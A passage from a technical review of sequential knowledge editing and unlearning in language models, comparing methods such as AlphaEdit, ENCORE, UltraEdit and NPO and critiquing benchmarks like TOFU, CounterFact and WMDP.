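The corrected code removed the sudden collapse. After 5,000 successive edits, GPT-J rated the new answer more likely than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% under the original code. Gradual damage remained, and *Rebuilding ROME* reports the scores needed to separate it from the damage done by a single edit. The neighbour score was 80.6% when each of the 5,000 edits was made in a fresh copy of GPT-J, and 59.5% when all of them were made in one copy. Fang and colleagues measured 83.1% for unedited GPT-J on another sample from CounterFact. A fact's own edit therefore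 lowered the neighbour score by about 3 points, and the other 4,999 edits lowered it by about 21 more. The second drop is much better evidence of accumulating interference than the collapses were.

### Edited layers that dominate the model

One cause of the gradual damage may be that the norm of each edited matrix, a measure of the overall size of its entries, keeps growing. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

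Growth matters because each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a prediction. If a few layers produce much larger outputs than before, they dominate the total. In unedited Llama3-8B, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the combined size of these outputs. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, it accounted for almost 40%, and the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those from the rest of the model, which other tasks still need.

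The editing methods also made the probability of each new fact too high. Unedited Llama3-8B assigned correct answers to factual prompts an average probability of 49%. Facts inserted with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches, averaged 99%.

Gupta and colleagues' own method, ENCORE, addresses both problems. It stops strengthening an edit as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one, and it penalises the distance between the edited matrix and the original. It minimises

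$$\lambda_p\|\hat{W}K_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_n\|\hat{W} - W\|^2$$

where $K_0$ contains the keys of retained facts, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the keys and values of the new ones. MEMIT already uses the terms that protect retained facts and insert new ones. ENCORE adds the last term, which limits the total change even in directions where no retained fact happens to lie. With it, Llama3-8B went through 10,000 edits without a noticeable loss on six general tasks, including MMLU.

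### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

AlphaEdit attempts something stronger, which is to make edits that cannot affect retained facts at all. Fang and colleagues calculate each update in four steps:

1. They run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect the keys as the columns of $K_0$.
2. They split $K_0K_0^T$ into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how heavily the retained keys use it.
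3. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and place the others in a matrix $\hat{U}$. Multiplying an update by $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$ stops it from responding to the discarded directions.
4. They look for the update $\Delta P$ that best inserts the new facts, with penalties on its size and on any disturbance to the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$:

$$\text{minimize } \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

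If the retained keys had no component in the remaining directions, $PK_0$ would be zero and $(W + \Delta P)K_0$ would equal $WK_0$. The edited layer would then produce the same output for each retained fact as before, however many edits were made.

In their main test, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them and MEMIT on 65.7%. With AlphaEdit, performance on six general tasks stayed at its original level through 3,000 edits, while the other methods brought it close to zero by 2,000. But AlphaEdit lowered the neighbour score from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large loss for a method designed to preserve retained facts.

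Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores for edited and neighbouring facts after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. General abilities were stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Llama3-8B, which had started with the highest scores, lost the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to almost 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The model's score on this test also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, so the edits had damaged safety behaviour that nobody had targeted.

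Some of Suresh and Hariharan's other results are hard to interpret. On GPT-J, the success rate was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to have restored facts the model had really lost, and they leave open whether the recovery is an evaluation error. The edited models also produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or the published code caused it.

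Suresh and Hariharan's result for Llama3-8B after 10,000 edits is more credible, because it is close to that of the ENCORE experiments. They measured 69% success and a neighbour score of 53%, while Gupta and colleagues measured 73% and 53% in the ENCORE experiments. The table below gives results for Llama3-8B on CounterFact, with the first two rows from Fang and colleagues and the others from Gupta and colleagues.

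| Method | Edits | New answer preferred (%) | Neighbour score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 72.7 | 52.9 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 88.8 | 60.1 |

Even with ENCORE, the edited model lost about three quarters of the unedited model's margin over guessing on neighbouring facts. The test is hard because the wrong answer offered is the one the editor has just inserted for a similar subject. Still, general benchmarks showed almost none of this damage.

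### Leakage and regularisation

AlphaEdit's guarantee fails because real models have no unused directions. Liu, Liu and Li (*BetaEdit*, 2026) point out that $K_0K_0^T$ normally has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and an editor confined to it could not change anything. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero.

A small example shows how an edit can leak into retained keys. If those keys are (1, 0, 0.05), (1, 0, −0.05) and (0, 1, 0), their eigenvalues along the three axes are 2, 1 and 0.005, so a cutoff of 0.01 treats the third axis as empty. An edit to the key (1, 0, 1) can then use only the third entry. If it moves the output for that key by one unit, it also moves the output for (1, 0, 0.05) by a twentieth of a unit. One such leak is harmless, but thousands can add up. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept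 growing over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B and often exceeded MEMIT's, even though MEMIT uses no projection.

Their method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty for disturbing retained keys. It also recalculates the protected directions every 1,000 edits so that they cover earlier edits too. Liu and colleagues prove that accounting for earlier edits keeps the total weight change smaller, provided the edits do not oppose one another.

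They tested the method by making 10,000 edits one at a time, which is harder than using batches of 100, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all possible answers. On Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's success rate was zero by 5,000 edits, while BetaEdit's was 89% after 5,000 and 73% after 10,000. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's was still 96% after 5,000 edits, so the drop to 48% that Suresh and Hariharan observed at the same point looks more like an error in their run.

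The damage from BetaEdit was again local. After 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B scored 57.4 on MMLU, only 1.6 points lower than after 5,000. But it answered 10.2% of neighbouring CounterFact questions correctly, down from 21.8% before editing. On ZsRE, where the retained questions are unrelated to the edits, the share it answered correctly rose from 37.2% to 43.9%.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing overlap directly. The key normally comes from the last token of the subject's name. They instead took it from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. With the usual keys and protection for earlier edits, Llama3-8B had a success rate of 95.6% and an MMLU score of 59.8 after 2,000 edits. With the overlapping keys and the same protection, the success rate was zero and MMLU had fallen to 10.

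The model, the dataset and the number of edits were the same in both cases, so the comparison is stronger evidence that overlap causes damage than Hu and colleagues' measurements of overlap alone. The test is imperfect because the end of a prompt may also be a worse place to insert a fact. Even after 300 edits, the overlapping keys gave a success rate of 54.7%, compared with 96.8% in the other case.

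*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AlphaEdit's projection contributes anything. At the default cutoff, the projection removes only a few dozen directions from the edited matrix's input space, which has more than 14,000 dimensions in Llama3-8B. Switching it off barely changed the scores for edited facts, paraphrases and neighbours in most settings. The size penalty had a much larger effect. Performance collapsed when the penalty was very weak, and strengthening it recovered most of the loss.

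They then lowered the cutoff so that the projection removed more directions. This protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits much less successful, because the new facts also needed some of the removed directions.

FisherEdit replaces the projection with a penalty on each weight, which is larger for weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. After 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B, its neighbour score was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for the same method with an equal penalty on every weight. Most of the protection came from keeping updates small, and varying the penalty by weight added about 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues stopped at 1,000 edits, so they did not test whether this advantage lasts over more edits.

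### Two million edits

The best evidence against inevitable collapse comes from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*. For each fact, UltraEdit records two vectors at the position of the answer. One is the hidden state $h$, which is the input to the weights it will edit. The other is a gradient, which gives the direction in which the output should move to make the desired answer more likely. UltraEdit joins them into one vector $z$ and normalises each entry:

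$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. UltraEdit updates both statistics as it goes, which Gu and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. It then calculates the weight change for a whole batch in one step:

$$\Delta\theta = (H^TH + I)^{-1}H^TV$$

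The rows of $H$ are the hidden states, and the rows of $V$ are the normalised gradients after scaling. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the update, so UltraEdit limits growth much as ENCORE does.

Gu and colleagues built a set of more than two million questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used them to edit four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They counted an edit as successful if the model's answer matched the desired one.

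| Model | Success after 20,000 edits (%) | Success after 2 million (%) | Unrelated questions after 20,000 (%) | Unrelated questions after 2 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 84.0 | 81.7 | 64.0 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.7 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.7 | 83.5 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0 | 80.7 | 64.1 | 76.0 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of edits changed the success rate by less than 3 points in every model, so interference does not inevitably accumulate at the rate seen with ROME. In a test with 20,000 edits on ZsRE, the success rate fell from 84% to 36% without normalisation, and to 1% when Gu and colleagues stopped updating the statistics.

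The paper acknowledges that it did not test general abilities after two million edits. After 20,000 edits, only 1% as many, Llama-3-8B performed almost as well as before on four benchmarks, including MMLU. The model edited two million times cannot have collapsed completely, because it still answered most unrelated questions correctly, but it may have lost other skills.

The questions were also easier to edit than those in CounterFact. The target answers were the true ones from Wikidata, so many edits probably reinforced something the model already knew or half knew. CounterFact edits have to overcome the model's existing answer, as removal does. In Yang and colleagues' FisherEdit experiments, UltraEdit succeeded on only 52% of 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with almost 100% for AlphaEdit. This comparison may be unfair to UltraEdit, because its statistics had only 1,000 edits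 to settle and it was run as a baseline for a competing method.

Scores on unrelated questions rose by 9 to 12 points between 20,000 and two million edits, which raises another doubt, because knowledge that the edits left alone should not improve. The models were probably learning to answer Wikidata questions in general. That is useful for updating a model, but it could hide losses of particular facts.

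### Why early edits can help later ones

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why lifelong normalisation works. When they removed it from UltraEdit and two other editors, RLEdit and MALMEN, performance collapsed. They then measured success on the second half of a sequence of edits, with and without making the first half beforehand. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones had been made, the opposite of what would be expected if every edit used up some of the model's capacity for change.

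Their explanation is that early edits provide data for estimating the mean and spread of gradients in the current model, which the editor uses to normalise each new gradient. Both shift as the weights change, but a longer history gives better estimates. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the estimated mean shrinks towards zero as edits accumulate. They also show that accurate estimates, combined with a size penalty, keep updates limited in size and nearly at right angles to one another. Small updates keep the gradients from shifting much, so the next estimates are also accurate.

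This fits the interference formula, in which a fact does not move if its overlap with every edit is zero. But the proof assumes that the shifts in the gradients shrink quickly over time, which is close to assuming that the model remains stable. Ma and colleagues cannot observe the true shifts, so they checked that the running estimates changed less and less. This is weak support for the assumption, because a running average changes less over time anyway as each new batch becomes a smaller part of the total.

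The benefit also comes from the editor's statistics and doesn't mean that the model can store more facts. A short practice run on similar facts should provide much of the same benefit. StableEdit, the method Ma and colleagues propose, starts with such a run. It also uses full whitening, which accounts for correlations between the entries of a gradient instead of rescaling each one separately. They report that these changes make long sequences of edits more stable with little overhead.

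### The share of a model's facts

Even two million edits may affect only a small part of what a model knows. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give Llama3-8B room for about 16 billion bits. If storing a fact takes 50 bits, enough to identify a subject, a relation and an answer, Llama3-8B could hold 320 million facts and GPT-J could hold 240 million.

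| Result | Edits | Rough share of the facts the model could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of GPT-J under the original ROME code | 100 to 1,000 | 0.00004% to 0.0004% |
| Decline of Llama3-8B under AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 0.002% |
| ENCORE and BetaEdit on Llama3-8B | 10,000 | 0.003% |
| UltraEdit on Llama-3-8B | 2,000,000 | 0.6% |

These shares are rough. At 20 bits per fact, UltraEdit's share would be about 0.25%, and at 100 bits it would be 1.25%. The two-bit figure also describes capacity, and a real model may hold far fewer facts than it has room for. If Llama-3-8B held only a tenth of the facts it has room for, two million edits would correspond to about 6% of them. But some of the Wikidata answers were probably new to the model, and inserting those did not replace existing knowledge.

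The estimate is rough, but models that failed after a few thousand edits had not run out of space for facts, because the edits involved only a few thousandths of a percent of their capacity. They much more likely failed because of how the editing methods wrote the changes into the weights. With so small a fraction edited, these experiments also provide little evidence about removing a tenth of what a model knows.

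### An overwritten answer is not a removed capability

The main limit of this evidence is that an edit replaces an answer, and the standard scores do not measure whether the old knowledge is gone. On CounterFact, an edit usually counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The old answer may still be likely, or may return when someone phrases the question differently.

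Gupta and colleagues found that about 70% of facts successfully edited as questions did not carry over when the model had to complete a sentence instead. After one edit, GPT-2 XL answered that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, but it completed a sentence about her birth with a date in 1869.

Edited facts also have limited influence on reasoning. On WikiBigEdit, another set of factual questions, Gu and colleagues found that after 17,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the desired answer to 80% of the edited questions but scored 36% on questions that required it to combine several facts. This result and the growth of edited layers both suggest that edits may work by overriding the rest of the model. If so, the original information may still be there, and the edit would be a form of suppression.

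The facts in these experiments also did not form a single capability. They were closer to the previous section's random collection than to a coherent domain such as virology, where several edits might concern the same virus. Liu and colleagues list repeated edits to one subject as a weakness of their method. When they made the keys overlap, every model they tested failed within 2,000 edits.

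## Experiments that enlarge the forget set, at once or in steps

Most unlearning methods keep training the model on the forget set until it stops reproducing the contents, so enlarging that set seems the most direct way to test whether removal degrades with scale. In the first experiments, from 2024, standard methods left a model mostly intact after trying to remove 1% of a small set of invented facts, but badly damaged it when trying to remove 10%. Other methods have since removed 20% without extra damage, and in one experiment 90%. Part of the difference comes from how strongly each method keeps training the model on facts it has already lost.

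### Gradient ascent

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Gradient ascent lowers this probability for the forget set $F$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ denotes the average over the forget set. This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

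Gradient ascent also makes unhelpfully small updates on facts the model knows well and nearly full-strength updates on facts it has already lost. Suppose the probability of an answer depends on a single score $z$ through $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $z$ is then $1-\pi$, which is 0.01 when the model gives the answer 99% probability and 0.99 once that probability has fallen to 1%.

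In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the TOFU authors. The model's general performance soon dropped to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen those authors, then lost that resemblance because it was producing gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied between forget sets, and they found no pattern in it.

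A common remedy is to train on the retain set $R$ at the same time:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This version is usually called gradient difference. The added term penalizes the model whenever retained answers become less likely, but it doesn't limit the other term, which can still decrease without bound.

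### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method Zhang and colleagues propose, makes the push fade as forgetting succeeds. It compares the current model with $\pi_0$, the model before unlearning:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

As an answer becomes less likely, $r$ approaches zero and so does the loss, which cannot go any lower. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example gets a weight of

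$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in the MUSE experiments. At that setting, the weight is still 0.77 when an answer has become a hundred times less likely, and it falls to 0.02 only when the answer is $10^{20}$ times less likely. A 40-token answer reaches that point once each token is about three times less likely, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is much less effective at slowing unlearning on answers of one or two words.

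Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates with gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number with NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal. A random collection of facts may satisfy this assumption, but examples from a single subject probably overlap too much.

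NPO also isn't selective, even though it collapses more slowly. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* tests NPO without a retain term on 10% of TOFU. The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer that the model reproduces in the right order.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Llama2-7B | Retraining without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.917 |
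| Llama2-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Llama2-7B | Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 |
| Llama2-7B | NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.848 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.640 | 0.637 |

NPO lowered the forget and retain scores to nearly the same level in both models. It did less harm than gradient ascent because it lowered both scores less. Most of the selectivity has to come from the retain term.

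### TOFU's three forget sets

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark with forget sets of several sizes. It has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the set) using four methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference.

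With the 1% set, the models kept their general performance but were still easy to distinguish from a model that had never seen the two authors. With the larger sets, some models came closer to one retrained without the forgotten authors, but all the methods caused severe losses on other material. The losses were greatest on material similar to the forget set. In one run on the 5% set, scores fell sharply on the other invented authors, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on general world facts.

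Maini and colleagues suggest that very small portions of the training data may be easier to unlearn, but their models also received far more training on the larger forget sets. Each run made five passes through the forget set with 32 questions per update, or about 6 updates for 40 questions, 31 for 200 and 63 for 400. The benchmark requires computation to grow in proportion to the forget set. A model that has had only six updates, several at a reduced learning rate, may be intact simply because it received so little training.

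They did try up to ten passes on the 1% set, which has 40 questions, and no method reached their threshold for successful forgetting. But those ten passes amount to only about 12 updates, the same number as two passes through the 5% set. When Zhang and colleagues checked the model after every update on the 1% set, gradient ascent performed best after the sixth and then deteriorated drastically, so even 40 questions were enough to ruin the model with slightly more training.

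The measure of general performance may also make the damage look more sudden than it is. TOFU's model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. If eight of them are 0.8 and one falls to 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one very low score would not disappear in the average. It is a sensible choice for spotting broken models but less suitable for measuring how damage grows.

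### When more questions make the same gap look worse

TOFU's score for forgetting has a more serious problem, because it depends on the number of questions in the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The average covers five wrong answers, and the exponents keep answers from scoring lower just because they are longer. A model that knows the fact should have a low ratio. Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and a model trained without the forget set, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

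The test finds the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions. If 50% of the retrained model's ratios lie below some value and 60% of the unlearned model's do, the gap at that value is 0.1. TOFU's forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as $D$ if both collections came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, and researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as a pass.

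With $n$ questions per model, small p-values are approximately

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

For a fixed gap, the p-value therefore falls exponentially as the number of questions grows. The p-values in the table come from the standard test, calculated exactly for 40 questions.

| Share of TOFU | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.1 | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
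| 5% | 200 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.04 | 0.095 |

An unlearned model with a gap of 0.1 would get a nearly perfect score on the 1% set and fail on the 10% set, although it would be equally close to the retrained model on both. With 2,000 questions, half of TOFU, the p-value would be about 0.000000004. Forget quality would therefore decline steeply as the forget set grew, even if the method worked equally well at every size.

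The TOFU and NPO experiments both limited the problem by sampling at most 300 questions. With 300 questions, a gap of 0.1 gives a p-value of 0.10 and passes, whereas with 400 it would fail. The cap removes the distortion from comparisons between larger sets, but not from those between the 1%, 5% and 10% sets.

The number of questions also doesn't explain why Maini and colleagues' methods failed on the 1% set. Their p-values for Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01 there, which with 40 questions means a gap of more than a third, so those models were far from the retrained one. The number of questions matters more for newer methods, which come close enough to the retrained model for it to determine the result.

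*TULIP* (2026) still uses the p-value to score a new method. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports another weakness in the score, which changes considerably depending on whether the right answer in the ratio is in its original wording or paraphrased. Reporting the gap $D$ alongside the p-value, or using the same number of questions for every forget set, would remove the dependence on size with no downside.

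### Forgetting half of TOFU, then 90%

Zhang and colleagues tested larger forget sets than anyone had before. On TOFU's original splits, with Llama-2-7B-chat, several methods passed the p-value threshold of 0.05 with a 1% forget set, but only versions of NPO passed at 5%. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while largely preserving general performance. They then extended the benchmark to 20%, 30% and 50%. NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%, but at 50% its p-value was around 0.001, below the threshold.

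The result at 50% is worse than the earlier passes, but by less than one might infer from the p-values. With the limit of 300 questions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 0.11 and a p-value of 0.001 to a gap of 0.16, so the p-value falls by a factor of 50 while the gap grows by less than half.

Tuning also fixed the failure at 50%. Giving the retain term five times its usual weight raised the p-value above 0.05 and kept model utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 achieved both when forgetting 90% of TOFU.

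Protecting retained facts more strongly can improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific content, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. In their tests on the 10% set, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting, but raising it from 2 to 5 made it worse. The best weight therefore depends on the size of the forget set, and an experiment that uses one weight for every size will understate what the method can do.

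The 90% result is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 20 authors are left to retain, and the procedure weights them so heavily that it starts to resemble retraining on them. The removed facts also came from a short round of fine-tuning, and the proof in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggests that such facts are the easiest to remove. Ninety percent of TOFU covers 180 invented people, and facts about them are a tiny part of the information in Llama-2-7B.

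### Larger sets of news articles

MUSE uses real text and a much larger forget set than TOFU. Lee and colleagues enlarged its news forget set to 3.3 million tokens and measured retained knowledge at four sizes. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a term to protect retained knowledge. Retained knowledge fell as the forget set grew.

This experiment doesn't hold the number of updates or the removal depth constant. Lee and colleagues stopped each run after the first full pass that left the retain score below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if none did. At the standard size, the original model scored 55.2 and the retrained model 55.0, so a loss of about 0.2 points was enough to end the run. Many runs probably stopped after a single pass, and a pass through 3.3 million tokens contains about four times as many updates as one through 0.8 million.

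The decline in MUSE applies to anyone who uses these methods with these settings, but it may be due more to a stopping rule that checks too rarely than to the number of articles.

### Vision-language models and the effect of model size

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on models that process both images and text. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, they argue that many earlier results in this area mean little because the models had never properly learned the facts they were supposed to forget. They created 20 fictitious people, with many images and questions for each, and fine-tuned two versions of LLaVA-1.5 until the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced 91.5% of the key personal details and the 13-billion-parameter version 96.4%. They then used five methods to remove one to four of the people (5% to 20%).

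As the share of people removed rose, the models disclosed fewer details about the targets but also lost more knowledge of everyone else. Gradient difference preserved the most knowledge of the retained people, and NPO the least. The number of passes was again fixed, so removing four people took about 40 updates and removing one took about 10. The greater forgetting at 20% confirms that the depth of the removal increased along with its size, so the damage to other knowledge can't be attributed to size alone.

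The decline was flatter in the 13B model than in the 7B one. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters absorb the updates. But the larger model also forgot less. The table shows the percentage of personal details each model still reproduced after the removal of 20%, when the question named the person.

| Method | 7B, retained people | 7B, forgotten people | 13B, retained people | 13B, forgotten people |
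|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 56.7 | 27.1 | 68.3 | 40.0 |
| Gradient difference | 74.6 | 28.6 | 78.1 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 50.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 36.1 |

With every method, the 13B model retained more information about both groups than the 7B model did, so the results don't compare the two sizes at the same level of forgetting. Kwon and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both, and those settings may simply change a larger model less. Unlearning may be easier to do cleanly in larger models, or larger models may need more updates and then end up with the same damage.

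Results on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, are mixed. NPO lowered the 7B model's score by 2.6 points and the 13B model's by only 0.3. Gradient difference lowered both scores by about 0.6 points, even though it removed less from the larger model.

Kwon and colleagues also looked for signs of suppression. They ranked the true detail among all the alternatives in the dataset by the probability the model assigned it, from 0 (least probable) to 100 (most probable). This score rose as the forget set grew, even though the models reproduced fewer details, and they take the rise as a sign that the information was only masked. With 20% removed, however, the 7B model's scores were between 50 and 58, and random ranking would score about 50. If the scores started below 50, the rise could also mean that the models had stopped assigning the true answer an unusually low probability.

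### Steady damage from 200 to 800 examples

DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, did not get worse over the same range of 5% to 20%. It gives the model a definite point at which to stop forgetting. DareU first trains a small classifier to predict which author's data an answer came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the unlearned model for answers that the classifier doesn't attribute to a forgotten author. A separate term keeps the model's answers about other authors close to those of the original model.

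Gradient ascent would rank a model that repeats one meaningless word above a model that gives a plausible wrong answer, because the repetition makes the true answer less likely. The classifier reverses this ranking. In one example, it gave a score of 0.9998 to the original answer about a forgotten author, 0.28 to a string of repeated words and 0.006 to the retrained model's fluent but wrong answer. Lower scores are better, so the reward favours the answer a retrained model would give.

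The developers removed 200, 400 and 800 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from Llama2-7B. The combined score in the table measures how closely the model matches the retrained model on forgotten, retained and general questions, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Examples removed | Retain score, DareU | Retain score, retrained model | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.108 | 0.826 |
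| 400 | 0.797 | 0.917 | 0.120 | 0.816 |
| 800 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.086 | 0.812 |

Removing 200 examples lowered the retain score by about a tenth, and removing 600 more did not lower it further. The damage seems to come from running the procedure at all, regardless of how many examples are removed. Each comparison uses a model retrained for the same forget set, so the result avoids the p-value trap.

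This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that damage must grow with the forget set, at least over this range. It covers only one model, one dataset of separate invented people, and forget sets of up to 20%. The method also requires knowing which author each training example belongs to, and its creators acknowledge that it may not work for a model's original training data, which developers often cannot access.

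### A small part of the forget set can be enough

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that using less text for unlearning often doesn't remove less, which suggests that the amount of text doesn't always determine how hard removal is. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. The team applied RMU and NPO to Zephyr-7B-β with random samples of the texts that accompany WMDP's biology questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

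| Share of the forget set used | RMU, biology (%) | RMU, MMLU (%) | NPO, biology (%) | NPO, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| 10% | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| 100% | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |

A random 5% of the forget set lowered the biology score about as much as the full set did. More elaborate ways of choosing the 5% worked no better than random selection. Pal and colleagues found the same effect with cybersecurity texts and with MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books.

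The smaller samples needed more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with 1% of the texts it needed more than 70 to reach the same result. Seventy passes through 1% of the texts involve 70% as many examples as one pass through all of them, so the amount of training was nearly the same. The method needed a certain number of updates, and it hardly mattered whether they came from many texts or from repeating a few.

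Pal and colleagues then reduced the forget set further. They had another language model pick out the words in each text most relevant to biosecurity, such as the names of bacteria, and trained only on those words. After 300 passes, this achieved most of the effect of training on the full texts. When given the start of a biology text, all of the unlearned models continued it with nonsense.

A list of words cannot contain the facts in thousands of articles. The method more likely trains the model to break down when it detects a subject's vocabulary, which would be suppression. A few examples are enough to identify the subject, so the rest are redundant. Pal and colleagues also attribute the effect to correlations between the texts, and expect it to be much weaker when the items in the forget set are independent.

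The extra texts may make the removal harder to undo, even if they don't make it look more complete at first. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned some of the NPO models on 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, those unlearned with small samples recovered their biology knowledge faster. Adversarial prompts, however, recovered about as much from models unlearned with 5% or 10% of the texts as from the model unlearned with all of them.

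### Facts the model never learned

A forget set can also contain facts the model doesn't know. A developer removing a subject from a commercial model usually can't check which facts the model learned, so a broader forget set is likely to include more unknown ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect of including unknown facts. They took 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They trained the model on two of the groups, then ran gradient ascent for 60 updates on either one learned group or that group plus the unseen one. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answers.

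| Facts | Before | Forget set of known facts | Forget set of known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, same authors, not in the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
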